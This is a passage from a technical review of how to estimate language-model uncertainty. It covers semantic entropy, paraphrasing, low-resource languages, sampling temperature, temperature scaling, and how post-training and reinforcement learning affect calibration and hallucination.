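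Of 270 questions the model got right with the passage, its answers to 175 varied when the passage was removed. The other 95 didn't fit this pattern, because the model gave the same answer every time even without the passage. It got 54 of these right, presumably from memory, and 41 (43%) wrong. For example, when asked what AFC stands for, it said "American Football Conference" with a passage about the Super Bowl and "Asian Football Confederation" without it.

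The study used only one model and one set of questions. Also, cutting a passage from the end doesn't always remove the same amount of relevant information. If the answer is in the first sentence, even the shortest version may contain it.

### Changing the wording instead of the seed

Rewording a question changes the model's input and therefore its distribution over answers, whereas changing the seed does not. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" and always "Sydney" to "Which city is Australia's capital?" Ten samples from either wording have an entropy of 0, but pooling five from each gives 0.69 nats. If the model instead gave each city half the time under both wordings, the pooled entropy would be the same, but resampling one question would be enough to reveal the split.

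Rewording a question tests whether the answer stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, and this test can be used even at T = 0. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang and Chen (2024) ask a model several versions of a question and use the similarity of its answers as the confidence estimate. They report much better calibration than their baseline, using rewording rules simple enough for a user to memorise.

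*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared rewording the question with raising the temperature. Rewording improved calibration more than any other meaning-preserving change to the question, without reducing accuracy. Raising the temperature improved calibration but reduced accuracy. As the number of rewordings grew, epistemic uncertainty accounted for more of the improvement and aleatoric uncertainty for less. An answer that changes with the phrasing suggests that the model hasn't reliably connected the fact to the meaning of the question, though the label "epistemic" is debatable because the weights are the same for every wording.

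Resampling has improved accuracy more than varying the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave Google's LaMDA-137B the same worked examples in 40 different orders, decoded greedily each time and took the most common answer. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 samples from one fixed prompt raised it to 27.7%. Reordering examples is a milder change than rewording a question, so this result doesn't settle whether resampling or varying the prompt better reveals what a model doesn't know.

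Rewording can also change the question by accident. The procedure in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) has a language model rewrite each question, then checks that the rewrite isn't empty, differs from the original and ends with a question mark. A rewrite could pass all three checks and still be a different question. GPT-4o-mini would probably answer "What does AFC stand for in American football?" differently from the original, but only because the rewrite adds the missing context.

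### Languages with little training data

Models know less, or can express less of what they know, in languages that are rare in their training data. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether error detectors also get worse in those languages. Four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The detectors included semantic entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT based on word counts. The table shows averages over the four models for questions about capitals and county seats.

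| Language | Correct answers | AUROC of SelfCheckGPT | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| German | 64% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors are fairly robust, because AUROC falls much less than accuracy. But the two scales aren't comparable, because an AUROC of 0.5 is already chance. From English to Urdu, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.21 above chance to 0.09 above chance, a loss of 57%, while accuracy fell by 66%. SelfCheckGPT lost about 29% of its margin over chance. On questions about official languages, semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 in all five languages, even though accuracy in Bengali was less than half that in English.

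Marking errors may have made the detectors look worse than they were. A program marked an answer right only if it contained the reference answer. For questions about capitals, its marks agreed with a human judge's in 90% of English cases but only 80% to 82% of cases in the other languages. Most of the errors outside English were correct answers marked wrong because of an unexpected spelling.

On multiple-choice questions about science and the humanities, the two sampling methods were weak even in English, with average AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.62. In Hindi and Bengali, the averages were between 0.53 and 0.57. The models had to give a letter and a short explanation, so some of the measured variation may have come from the wording of the explanations.

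Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations generally did better than both sampling methods, but they needed labelled answers in the language being tested. On Urdu questions about capitals, one type of classifier had an average AUROC of 0.70 when trained on Urdu answers and 0.52 when trained only on English ones. This favours sampling methods in languages with few labelled answers.

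## How the choice of temperature changes the estimate

Every method that compares sampled answers depends on the sampling temperature. The studies described so far mostly used temperatures between 0.5 and 1, so some of the differences between their results may come from this setting. The best temperature varies with the model and the set of questions, and finding it usually takes questions with known answers.

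### Too little variation and too much

Suppose a model is asked two questions, each with two possible one-token answers. At T = 1, it gives its preferred answer 95% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second. The table shows how often ten samples would all agree.

| Temperature | 95/5 question | 60/40 question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
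| 2 | 13% | 0.3% |

At T = 0.1, the samples suggest high confidence in both answers. At T = 2, they usually disagree on the first question and nearly always disagree on the second. A rule that flags any disagreement would work best at T = 0.5, where it passes nearly all attempts at the first question and flags nearly all attempts at the second.

Vote share and entropy measure how much the samples disagree, so they work better at a high temperature than this rule does. But they lose some contrast as the temperature rises. The average share of the preferred answer is 95% against 60% at T = 1, and 81% against 55% at T = 2. With only ten samples, chance can easily hide the smaller difference.

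High temperatures affect long answers more than short ones. Suppose that at every position in a twenty-token answer, the model puts 99% on one token and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 1,000 others. At T = 1, 82% of samples would have the top token at all twenty positions. At T = 1.5, the top token's probability falls to 68% at each position, and that share falls to about 0.05%. The samples would then differ even on questions the model knows well, because nearly all of them would contain tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

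### The settings in the first semantic entropy studies

Kuhn and colleagues measured this trade-off on TriviaQA. As they raised the temperature, the sampled answers varied more in wording and were less often correct. Semantic entropy and the length-normalised entropy of the strings both had their highest AUROC at T = 0.5. They point out that *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used T = 1 to test predictive entropy, which by their measurements would have made that method look considerably weaker. A comparison between two methods can therefore depend on whether the chosen temperature suits one of them.

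Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at T = 1 and say they did not find semantic entropy "particularly sensitive" to the details of sampling. They took one more answer at T = 0.1 and checked only that one for correctness, so the temperature of the ten samples could change the uncertainty score but not which answers counted as right.

Truncation may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Farquhar and colleagues sampled from only the 50 most probable tokens and applied top-p truncation with p = 0.9, which removes most of the improbable tokens that cause problems at higher temperatures. In the twenty-token example, this truncation would leave only the top token at every position. They also used chat models instead of base models, and post-training can make a model's probabilities more or less concentrated, so the same T may not produce the same amount of variation.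 But in later tests on chat models, temperature could still matter a great deal.

### Mixing several temperatures

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found no temperature that worked everywhere. They tested four Falcon, Mistral and Llama models on general knowledge, biology and school mathematics, with five samples per question at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. Semantic entropy worked best for Falcon-40B at T = 0.6 on TriviaQA but at T = 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it worked best at T = 1. As in the 2024 study, they always checked the correctness of an answer generated at T = 0.1, so these differences come from the uncertainty scores.

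Their alternative draws each sample at a different temperature. For five samples, the temperatures are 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1, and the program then compares the answers as usual. This version uses each of the five values exactly once, although the name "Monte Carlo" suggests random choice. The samples at low temperatures mostly repeat the model's preferred answer, while those at higher temperatures are more likely to include other answers.

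Cecere and colleagues compared the mixture with the best single temperature for each combination of model, question set and uncertainty method. This is a demanding standard, because finding that temperature requires labelled answers and they chose it using the test questions themselves. They also tested two simpler choices: the temperature that did best on average across other models and question sets, and a temperature picked at random. The table shows how far each fell short of the best AUROC, as a percentage of that AUROC. The averages for individual methods are calculated from the published scores.

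| Uncertainty method | Mixed temperatures | Best on average elsewhere | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Number of distinct meanings | 2.3% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 3.0% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Entropy of the strings | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| P(True) | 9.2% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| All 68 combinations | 3.77% | 5.34% | 5.85% |

A temperature that worked well on other models and question sets was on average only slightly better than a random one. The clearest failure was semantic entropy for Falcon-40B on SVAMP, where the temperature chosen this way gave an AUROC of 0.654, compared with 0.768 for the best single temperature and 0.781 for mixing temperatures.

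Mixing temperatures has only a small advantage on average. At an AUROC of around 0.75, the difference between a shortfall of 3.77% and one of 5.34% is about 0.012. Mixing beat the temperature chosen from other combinations in 63% of cases. Cecere and colleagues describe mixing as statistically level with the best single temperature, but some gaps are large. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.824 at its best temperature and 0.754 with the mixture.

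P(True) also performed worse with mixing than with a random temperature. P(True) relies on the model's own judgment, so added variety may help it less. One very poor result, for Falcon-7B-Instruct on biomedical questions, increases the average shortfall, but mixing is still worse than a random temperature when that result is excluded.

At a fixed temperature, the share of samples with the answer "Canberra" estimates the probability of that answer at that temperature. When samples from five temperatures are mixed, the share estimates an average over five different distributions. It can still be used to rank questions by uncertainty, but it is a less direct estimate of the model's own probability.

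### More variety without better detection

In September 2026, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY published *From Tokens to Semantics*, which tested higher temperatures as well. They drew ten answers per question at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.2, and gave features of these samples to a classifier trained on labelled answers. The features included the number of semantic clusters, other measures of how much the meanings varied, and the token probabilities.

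At higher temperatures, all ten answers generally fell into one cluster less often. The extra variety did not consistently make wrong answers easier to detect, even though it should help a method that relies on disagreement. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, averaged over three versions, on two question sets.

| Questions | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.634 | 0.706 |
| AmbigQA | 0.700 | 0.461 |

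HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts. As the temperature rose, the share of these questions whose answers all fell into one meaning cluster dropped from 89% to 79%, and detection improved. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the classifier did best at the temperature where the answers most often formed a single cluster. Some AmbigQA questions have several acceptable answers, so additional meanings don't necessarily indicate errors.

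Each set had only about 200 questions, and the 95% confidence intervals in the study's main tests were often about 0.2 wide. The improvement on HotpotQA could therefore be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the fall of 0.24 on AmbigQA. The figures also come from a trained classifier that uses token probabilities as well as meanings, so semantic entropy alone might respond differently. They do show that variety in the answers helps only if it appears mainly on questions the model gets wrong.

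### Fitting the temperature to known answers

A developer can calculate a suitable temperature from a set of questions with correct answers. This method, called temperature scaling, adjusts only T, not the network's weights. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues applied it to networks that sort inputs into fixed classes in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017).

For a language model, the program feeds in each question x together with the correct answer, whose tokens are y_1, y_2 and so on. At each position, it looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It then chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, the total surprisal of the correct tokens:

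L(T) = −sum_t ln p(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t−1); T)

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model always gives one of them 90% probability, but that answer is right only 70% of the time. The average loss at T = 1 is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or 0.76 nats. The two logits differ by ln 9, or 2.20. Dividing them by T lowers the 90% to 70% when their difference becomes ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which requires a T of about 2.6. At that temperature the average loss is 0.61 nats, the lowest possible for any T.

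The derivative of the loss shows why the procedure finds this value. For a single token, −ln p(y) = ln Z − z_y/T, where z_y is the logit of the correct token and Z is the sum in the softmax formula. The derivative of ln Z is −μ/T², as before, with μ the model's average logit at temperature T, so

dL/dT = sum_t (z_y − μ)/T²

The sum is zero when the average logit of the correct tokens equals the average expected under the model's probabilities. If it is lower than expected, the model is overconfident and raising T reduces the loss, while a higher average means the model is underconfident and T should be lowered.

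In this example, temperature scaling lowers the confidence from 90% to 70% on every question, which makes it accurate but doesn't help anyone find the errors. Scaling can help find errors when changing T changes how the questions rank by entropy, as with distributions C and D earlier. When a program estimates the entropy from ten samples, the fitted temperature also affects whether the samples vary enough to compare.

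### From tokens to meanings

A temperature that makes token probabilities accurate does not necessarily make the probabilities of whole answers' meanings accurate. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using Llama, Ministral and Qwen chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used three question sets: TriviaQA; Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches; and SQuAD, where the model also sees a passage containing the answer. For each set, they used about 60,000 labelled questions to fit the temperature, 2,000 to choose other settings and 2,000 to test.

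They tried two losses. One was the negative log-likelihood above. The other, called selective smoothing, treats a token differently depending on whether the model's most probable token is the correct one:

loss = −(1 − α) ln p(y_t), if the top token is correct

loss = −(α/V) sum_v ln p(v), if it is wrong

V is the size of the vocabulary, the sum runs over every token v in it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Positions where the top token is correct lower the temperature, because a lower T gives that token more probability. Positions where it is wrong raise the temperature, because the second expression is smallest when all tokens are equally probable. Neither loss accounts for meaning, so a different but equally good wording can count as an error.

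After fitting the temperature, Lamb and colleagues sampled ten answers per test question and grouped them by meaning. They computed the confidence in each group by seven methods, such as counting its answers or adding up their length-normalised probabilities. For each method, they chose the loss and α that gave the lowest Brier score on the 2,000 questions set aside for this purpose. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

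The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B, with entropy computed from the number of answers in each cluster. The answer marked right or wrong came either from the largest cluster or from greedy decoding.

| Questions | Answer marked | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Largest cluster | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| TriviaQA | Greedy | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
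| Natural Questions | Largest cluster | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| Natural Questions | Greedy | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | Largest cluster | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |
| SQuAD | Greedy | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, most of the improvement over T = 1 comes from using T = 0.5, which needs no labels. Fitting the temperature adds only 0.01 to 0.02. On SQuAD, fitting makes a much larger difference, and an evaluation at T = 1 would have suggested that semantic entropy hardly works on these questions.

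The rows for greedy answers are the better test of the uncertainty score, because the greedy answer is the same at every temperature. When the answer comes from the largest cluster, changing the temperature can change the answer as well as the score, so the errors to be detected can also change. On SQuAD, fitting the temperature raised the AUROC over T = 1 by 0.117 with greedy answers and by 0.211 with answers from the largest cluster. The 0.211 figure still matters to someone building a system, who can choose the answer and the score together.

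Calibration also improved, mainly on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the unadjusted models were poorly calibrated. But the fitted temperature was not always better. When Lamb and colleagues weighted clusters by length-normalised probability and graded greedy answers, Qwen scored 0.737 on Natural Questions with the fitted temperature and 0.745 with T = 0.5.

More elaborate adjustments did worse than a single temperature in most of these tests. The version of Platt scaling tested learns a separate multiplier and offset for every token in the vocabulary. Adaptive temperature scaling trains a small network to choose a temperature at each position. On SQuAD, with answers from the largest cluster, Platt scaling scored 0.665 and adaptive temperature scaling scored 0.579. Lamb and colleagues argue that such methods can reduce the loss by fitting common filler words, which have little bearing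 on whether the answer is right. A single temperature is less able to do this because it has to suit the whole answer.

### What the labelled answers add

Temperature scaling doesn't change what the model knows. The additional information comes from the labelled answers, which show how far the model's probabilities are from its actual accuracy on average. Fitting reduces this information to one temperature that applies to every new question, so it can't identify questions on which the model is more overconfident than usual.

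Picking the temperature with the best AUROC requires labels, even though people often describe semantic entropy as needing none. Kuhn and colleagues needed to know which answers were right to find that T = 0.5 was best on TriviaQA. A developer can avoid using labels by accepting a conventional temperature, but the AUROC may then be well below the best one reported elsewhere.

The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones that users will ask. In these tests, Lamb and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each set of questions, and the poor result for Falcon-40B on SVAMP shows how badly a temperature chosen elsewhere can perform. Estimating a single temperature probably takes far fewer than 60,000 labelled questions. But a developer who has that many could also train a classifier on the model's internal activations, and the fair comparison is then with that classifier, not with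 methods that use no labels.

### Limits that providers set

Developers can sweep or fit the sampling temperature only if the model's provider lets them change it, and Anthropic has restricted such changes in its recent models. In a migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, Anthropic told developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed for Claude Opus 4.7 in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and says it ignores them. According to LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to anything other than the default.

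Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject all three settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Some older models still accept them. According to a November 2026 note, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack Anthropic's watermark if the request sets a non-default temperature, which implies that the model still accepts one. OpenAI's reasoning models also rejected the temperature parameter in the tests reported in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*.

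If a service silently ignores the requested temperature, a researcher who asks for five temperatures gets five samples at the default and would conclude that temperature makes no difference. This is worse for an experiment than a rejected request. A researcher can check for it simply by comparing how much the answers vary at a very low and a high setting, using questions that the model doesn't always answer the same way.

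Developers can still send the same question several times to a model with a fixed temperature and compare the answers, but they can't mix temperatures or fit the sampling temperature to data. If they have labelled answers, they can correct the resulting confidence figures afterwards, but they can't recover an alternative answer that never appeared in the samples. Whoever runs a model with downloadable weights can set the sampling temperature themselves.

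## Whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy

Samples at T = 1 show how a model divides its probability among answers, but not whether to treat those probabilities as degrees of belief. A user can do so in practice if the model is calibrated, meaning that its answers are right about as often as their share of the samples implies. This test doesn't depend on what a belief is inside a neural network. Base models are often calibrated, but many models are not after post-training.

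### What log loss rewards

A base model learns by minimising log loss, the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next. Let q be how often a token really follows a certain kind of text, and p the probability the model gives it. If we lump all other tokens together, the average loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its derivative is

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The derivative of the average loss is zero only when the model's probability for a token equals the token's true frequency, so the loss is lowest there. If a token follows 60% of the time, assigning it a probability of 70% gives an average loss of 0.696 nats, while assigning it 60% gives 0.673.

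*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to whole texts. Kalai and colleagues consider the set A of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. They multiply the probabilities of these texts by a factor s, then rescale the probabilities of all texts to add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the total probability the model gives to A minus the share of real texts that belong to A. If these differ, a small change in s would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues call the size of the difference δ and expect it to be small in any model that can learn such a simple correction.

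Accurate token probabilities don't guarantee accurate probabilities for answers, because calibration is an average over many positions and errors can cancel. Suppose a model gives 80% probability to each of a set of names and equally many filler words, and the names are right 70% of the time and the filler words 90%. Together they are right 80% of the time, so the model's tokens are perfectly calibrated at that level, but answers that depend on the names are wrong more often than its probabilities imply.

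Differences in wording also make it harder to compare a model's probabilities with its accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that large models were well calibrated when they chose among lettered options. But a free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and log loss treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different strings.

### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why a model's probabilities over meanings can still match its accuracy. They group sampled answers by meaning, take the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence, and check whether that group's answer is correct.

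Their theory starts with a model that is miscalibrated in this sense. For example, its largest group might have 70% of the probability on a certain set of questions but be right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in that group by about 0.64 and rescaling would turn 70% into 60% and lower the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its confidence, would lower its loss. They then assume that training makes every improvement that is easy to learn.

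The adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can estimate, at every token, how often its answer will end up with each meaning. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. To make Paris a less likely answer, whether it would write "Paris" or "It's Paris", it needs to estimate how often its answer will end up meaning Paris. It doesn't need to know whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such estimates at every token, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment. They don't prove that training will find the addition, so their case depends heavily on experiments.

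They expected base models that answer directly to be well calibrated. They expected chain-of-thought reasoning to disturb calibration, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Training on rewards could also disturb it, because their argument only covers training with log loss. To test this, they ran more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1.

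| | Direct answers | Chain of thought on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

A base model was underconfident on school mathematics. The most common answer among its solutions was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of them.

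Calibration in the base models did not depend on size or accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly. Smaller models know fewer facts, and their sampled answers vary correspondingly more. This is strong evidence that variation at T = 1 can measure missing knowledge, at least on average over many questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one Mistral family. The base model and a version trained to imitate example conversations were both trained with log loss. They were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This suggests that calibration worsens because of the training objective, not because a text predictor has been turned into an assistant.

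To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers also trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models to predict the model's final answers directly from the question. They tested all three answer styles on school mathematics. Calibration was poor mostly where the add-on failed to predict the model's answers, chiefly with chain-of-thought answers. This is a correlation across 15 cases, but predicting a model's answers does not require the correct ones, so the add-on's success is not just another measure of accuracy.

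The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Rewards for the preferred answer

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Imagine many questions on which a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and both figures are accurate. If a right answer earns one point, choosing the favoured answer with frequency r earns, on average,

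0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r

This is highest at r = 1. Training therefore pushes the model to give the favoured answer every time. Ten samples then agree on every question, even though 40% of those answers are wrong and the model has learned no new facts. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues more generally that, without a term to preserve entropy, a model can do no better than put all its probability on a single correct solution. Splitting the probability among several correct solutions would earn the same reward, but nothing in the reward stops the model from dropping the alternatives.

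Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. A standard result gives the best distribution under such a penalty:

p(y) ∝ p_0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Here p_0 is the base model's distribution over answers y, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward rose in proportion to the base model's log-probability, so that r(y) = c ln p_0(y), the trained model's distribution would be proportional to p_0 raised to the power 1 + c/β. For one-token answers, sampling at T = 1 + c/β would then restore the base model exactly. But the reward also depends on other things, such as whether an answer is correct or polite, and these can change which answers are most probable. Changing the temperature never changes that order.

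Early evidence suggested that much of the change was reversible. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* included a quick test of models trained on human feedback. Their calibration looked very poor, but setting T = 2.5, which turns an 89/11 split back into 70/30, largely repaired it on three evaluations. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that temperature couldn't repair.

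OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer options A to D with how often those options were correct, using part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The pre-trained model was close to perfectly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration much worse. The report also describes large gains on TruthfulQA from training on human feedback, so post-training also changed which answers the model preferred.

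It is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds beyond sharpening. Wu and colleagues found that base models could perform about as well as versions trained with reinforcement learning when many solutions were generated at several temperatures and the best was selected. The base models could evidently already produce many of the solutions. But someone has to recognise the best one, and the trained models produce it in far fewer attempts.

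### Falling entropy in reasoning models

Developers train current reasoning models largely with verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem. Entropy often drops steeply during this training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The drop reinforces itself because rewarding successful answers concentrates the distribution on them, so the model samples fewer alternatives, and alternatives it never samples can't earn a reward.

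Lower entropy often comes with better performance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such training runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. Performance reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero and can't be lowered any further to improve performance. Losing entropy too early is harmful. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a stronger bonus for keeping entropy high slowed its decline and improved test results.

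The lost entropy comes from wrong answers as well as correct ones. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) examined GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others. Accuracy rose, but the model also became more confident in its wrong solutions, whereas the base model's confidence in wrong solutions had varied widely. One cause is that GRPO gives credit to a whole solution at once, which raises the probability of many tokens that didn't contribute to its success.

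*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. Comparing entropies between subjects could therefore be misleading, because a model trained on mathematics could have lower entropy on a mathematics problem than on a history question without being more likely to get it right.

Keeping the model close to its base version limits the damage to calibration. *CARE-RFT* (2026) measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A strict penalty for diverging from the base model kept this error at 0.125 but reduced accuracy on mathematics. A looser penalty allowed more sharpening and better reasoning, and the error was 0.132.

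Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of chance events. Their reward was the log-likelihood of the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the predicted probabilities are accurate. The reinforcement learning methods PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, while GRPO produced very overconfident ones. The study traced the difference to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers to the same prompt. However, most reasoning models are rewarded for correct answers rather than accurate probabilities, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding correctness alone won't produce calibration.

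### Why calibrated base models make errors

Good calibration doesn't make a base model truthful. Kalai and colleagues prove that it forces some errors, building on an earlier theorem from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They imagine a test that mixes real statements with an equal number of random errors, and use the language model to tell them apart. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

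error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false and |V| is the number of valid statements.

The factor of 2 arises because the model gives every false statement that passes the test a probability above 1/|E|, while each such statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Real statements that fail the test also add errors, because a calibrated model gives texts below the 1/|E| threshold about as much total probability as they have in real writing. The valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must go to errors.

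A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the test misclassifies 10% of statements, the model's error rate is at least 19% minus δ. Where facts follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, by the same reasoning as the Good–Turing estimate of unseen meanings. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

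The theorem doesn't make errors inevitable in an assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never err, but would have a large δ because its output doesn't resemble ordinary text. In the theorem, "calibrated" means that the model's probabilities match the training text at one threshold. An assistant could lack this calibration and still be right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence.

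Post-training could therefore teach models to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame common tests for discouraging it. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose telling the model a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

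p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from benchmarks. Developers choose training rewards separately from public tests. Some of those rewards discourage caution for reasons other than benchmarks, so new benchmarks alone would not change them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, a network that stands in for human raters during training, and found that it gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

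A model that is guessing may also give different answers across samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. If every date seems equally likely to the model, always choosing the same one earns no more reward than varying. By the earlier calculation, reward training pushes a model to repeat an answer only if the model already favours that answer, so it should hide partial ignorance more than complete ignorance.

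### How much one temperature can undo

A single temperature can undo the part of post-training that sharpens all of a model's probabilities to a similar degree. This sharpening seems to account for most of the miscalibration on multiple-choice questions. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the expected calibration error of post-trained models before and after fitting a temperature.

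| Model | Unadjusted | Temperature fitted to labelled answers | Temperature fitted to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The method in the last column uses the base model, instead of correct answers, as a guide to how confident the post-trained model should be, and it works nearly as well as using correct answers. But Luo and colleagues also found that two different changes lay behind the overconfidence. On some questions, both models chose the same answer through similar intermediate steps, and the post-trained model was just more confident. On others, their processing diverged partway through the network and they chose different answers. A temperature can make the confidence in the new answer more accurate on average, but it can't change the answer back to the base model's.

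A single temperature cannot correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. The post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested with chain-of-thought were underconfident on school mathematics, which would generally require a lower temperature, and overconfident on harder problems, which would require a higher one. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced adaptive temperature scaling to handle such differences and reported calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier methods, though Lamb and colleagues later got better results with a single temperature.

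Raising the temperature is a harder fix for free text than for a choice among four answer letters, because it also makes irrelevant tokens more probable. Suppose reinforcement learning has turned a 70/30 split between two tokens into odds of a million to one. Restoring the split takes a temperature of about 16. At that temperature, 100,000 irrelevant tokens with logits 25 below the top token's would together be more than 20,000 times as probable as the top token. Text becomes incoherent at much lower temperatures. When *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tried to make small models' outputs fit target distributions by raising the temperature, no model kept more than 30% of its outputs valid at T = 3. Further training achieved a better combination of valid outputs and fit than any temperature.

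Temperature scaling can also bring confidence figures closer to a model's accuracy without helping a user find errors. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied it to the confidence that a reasoning model stated in words on medical questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which turns a stated 90% into 51% and a stated 99% into 52% but leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

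## Errors that stay the same in every sample

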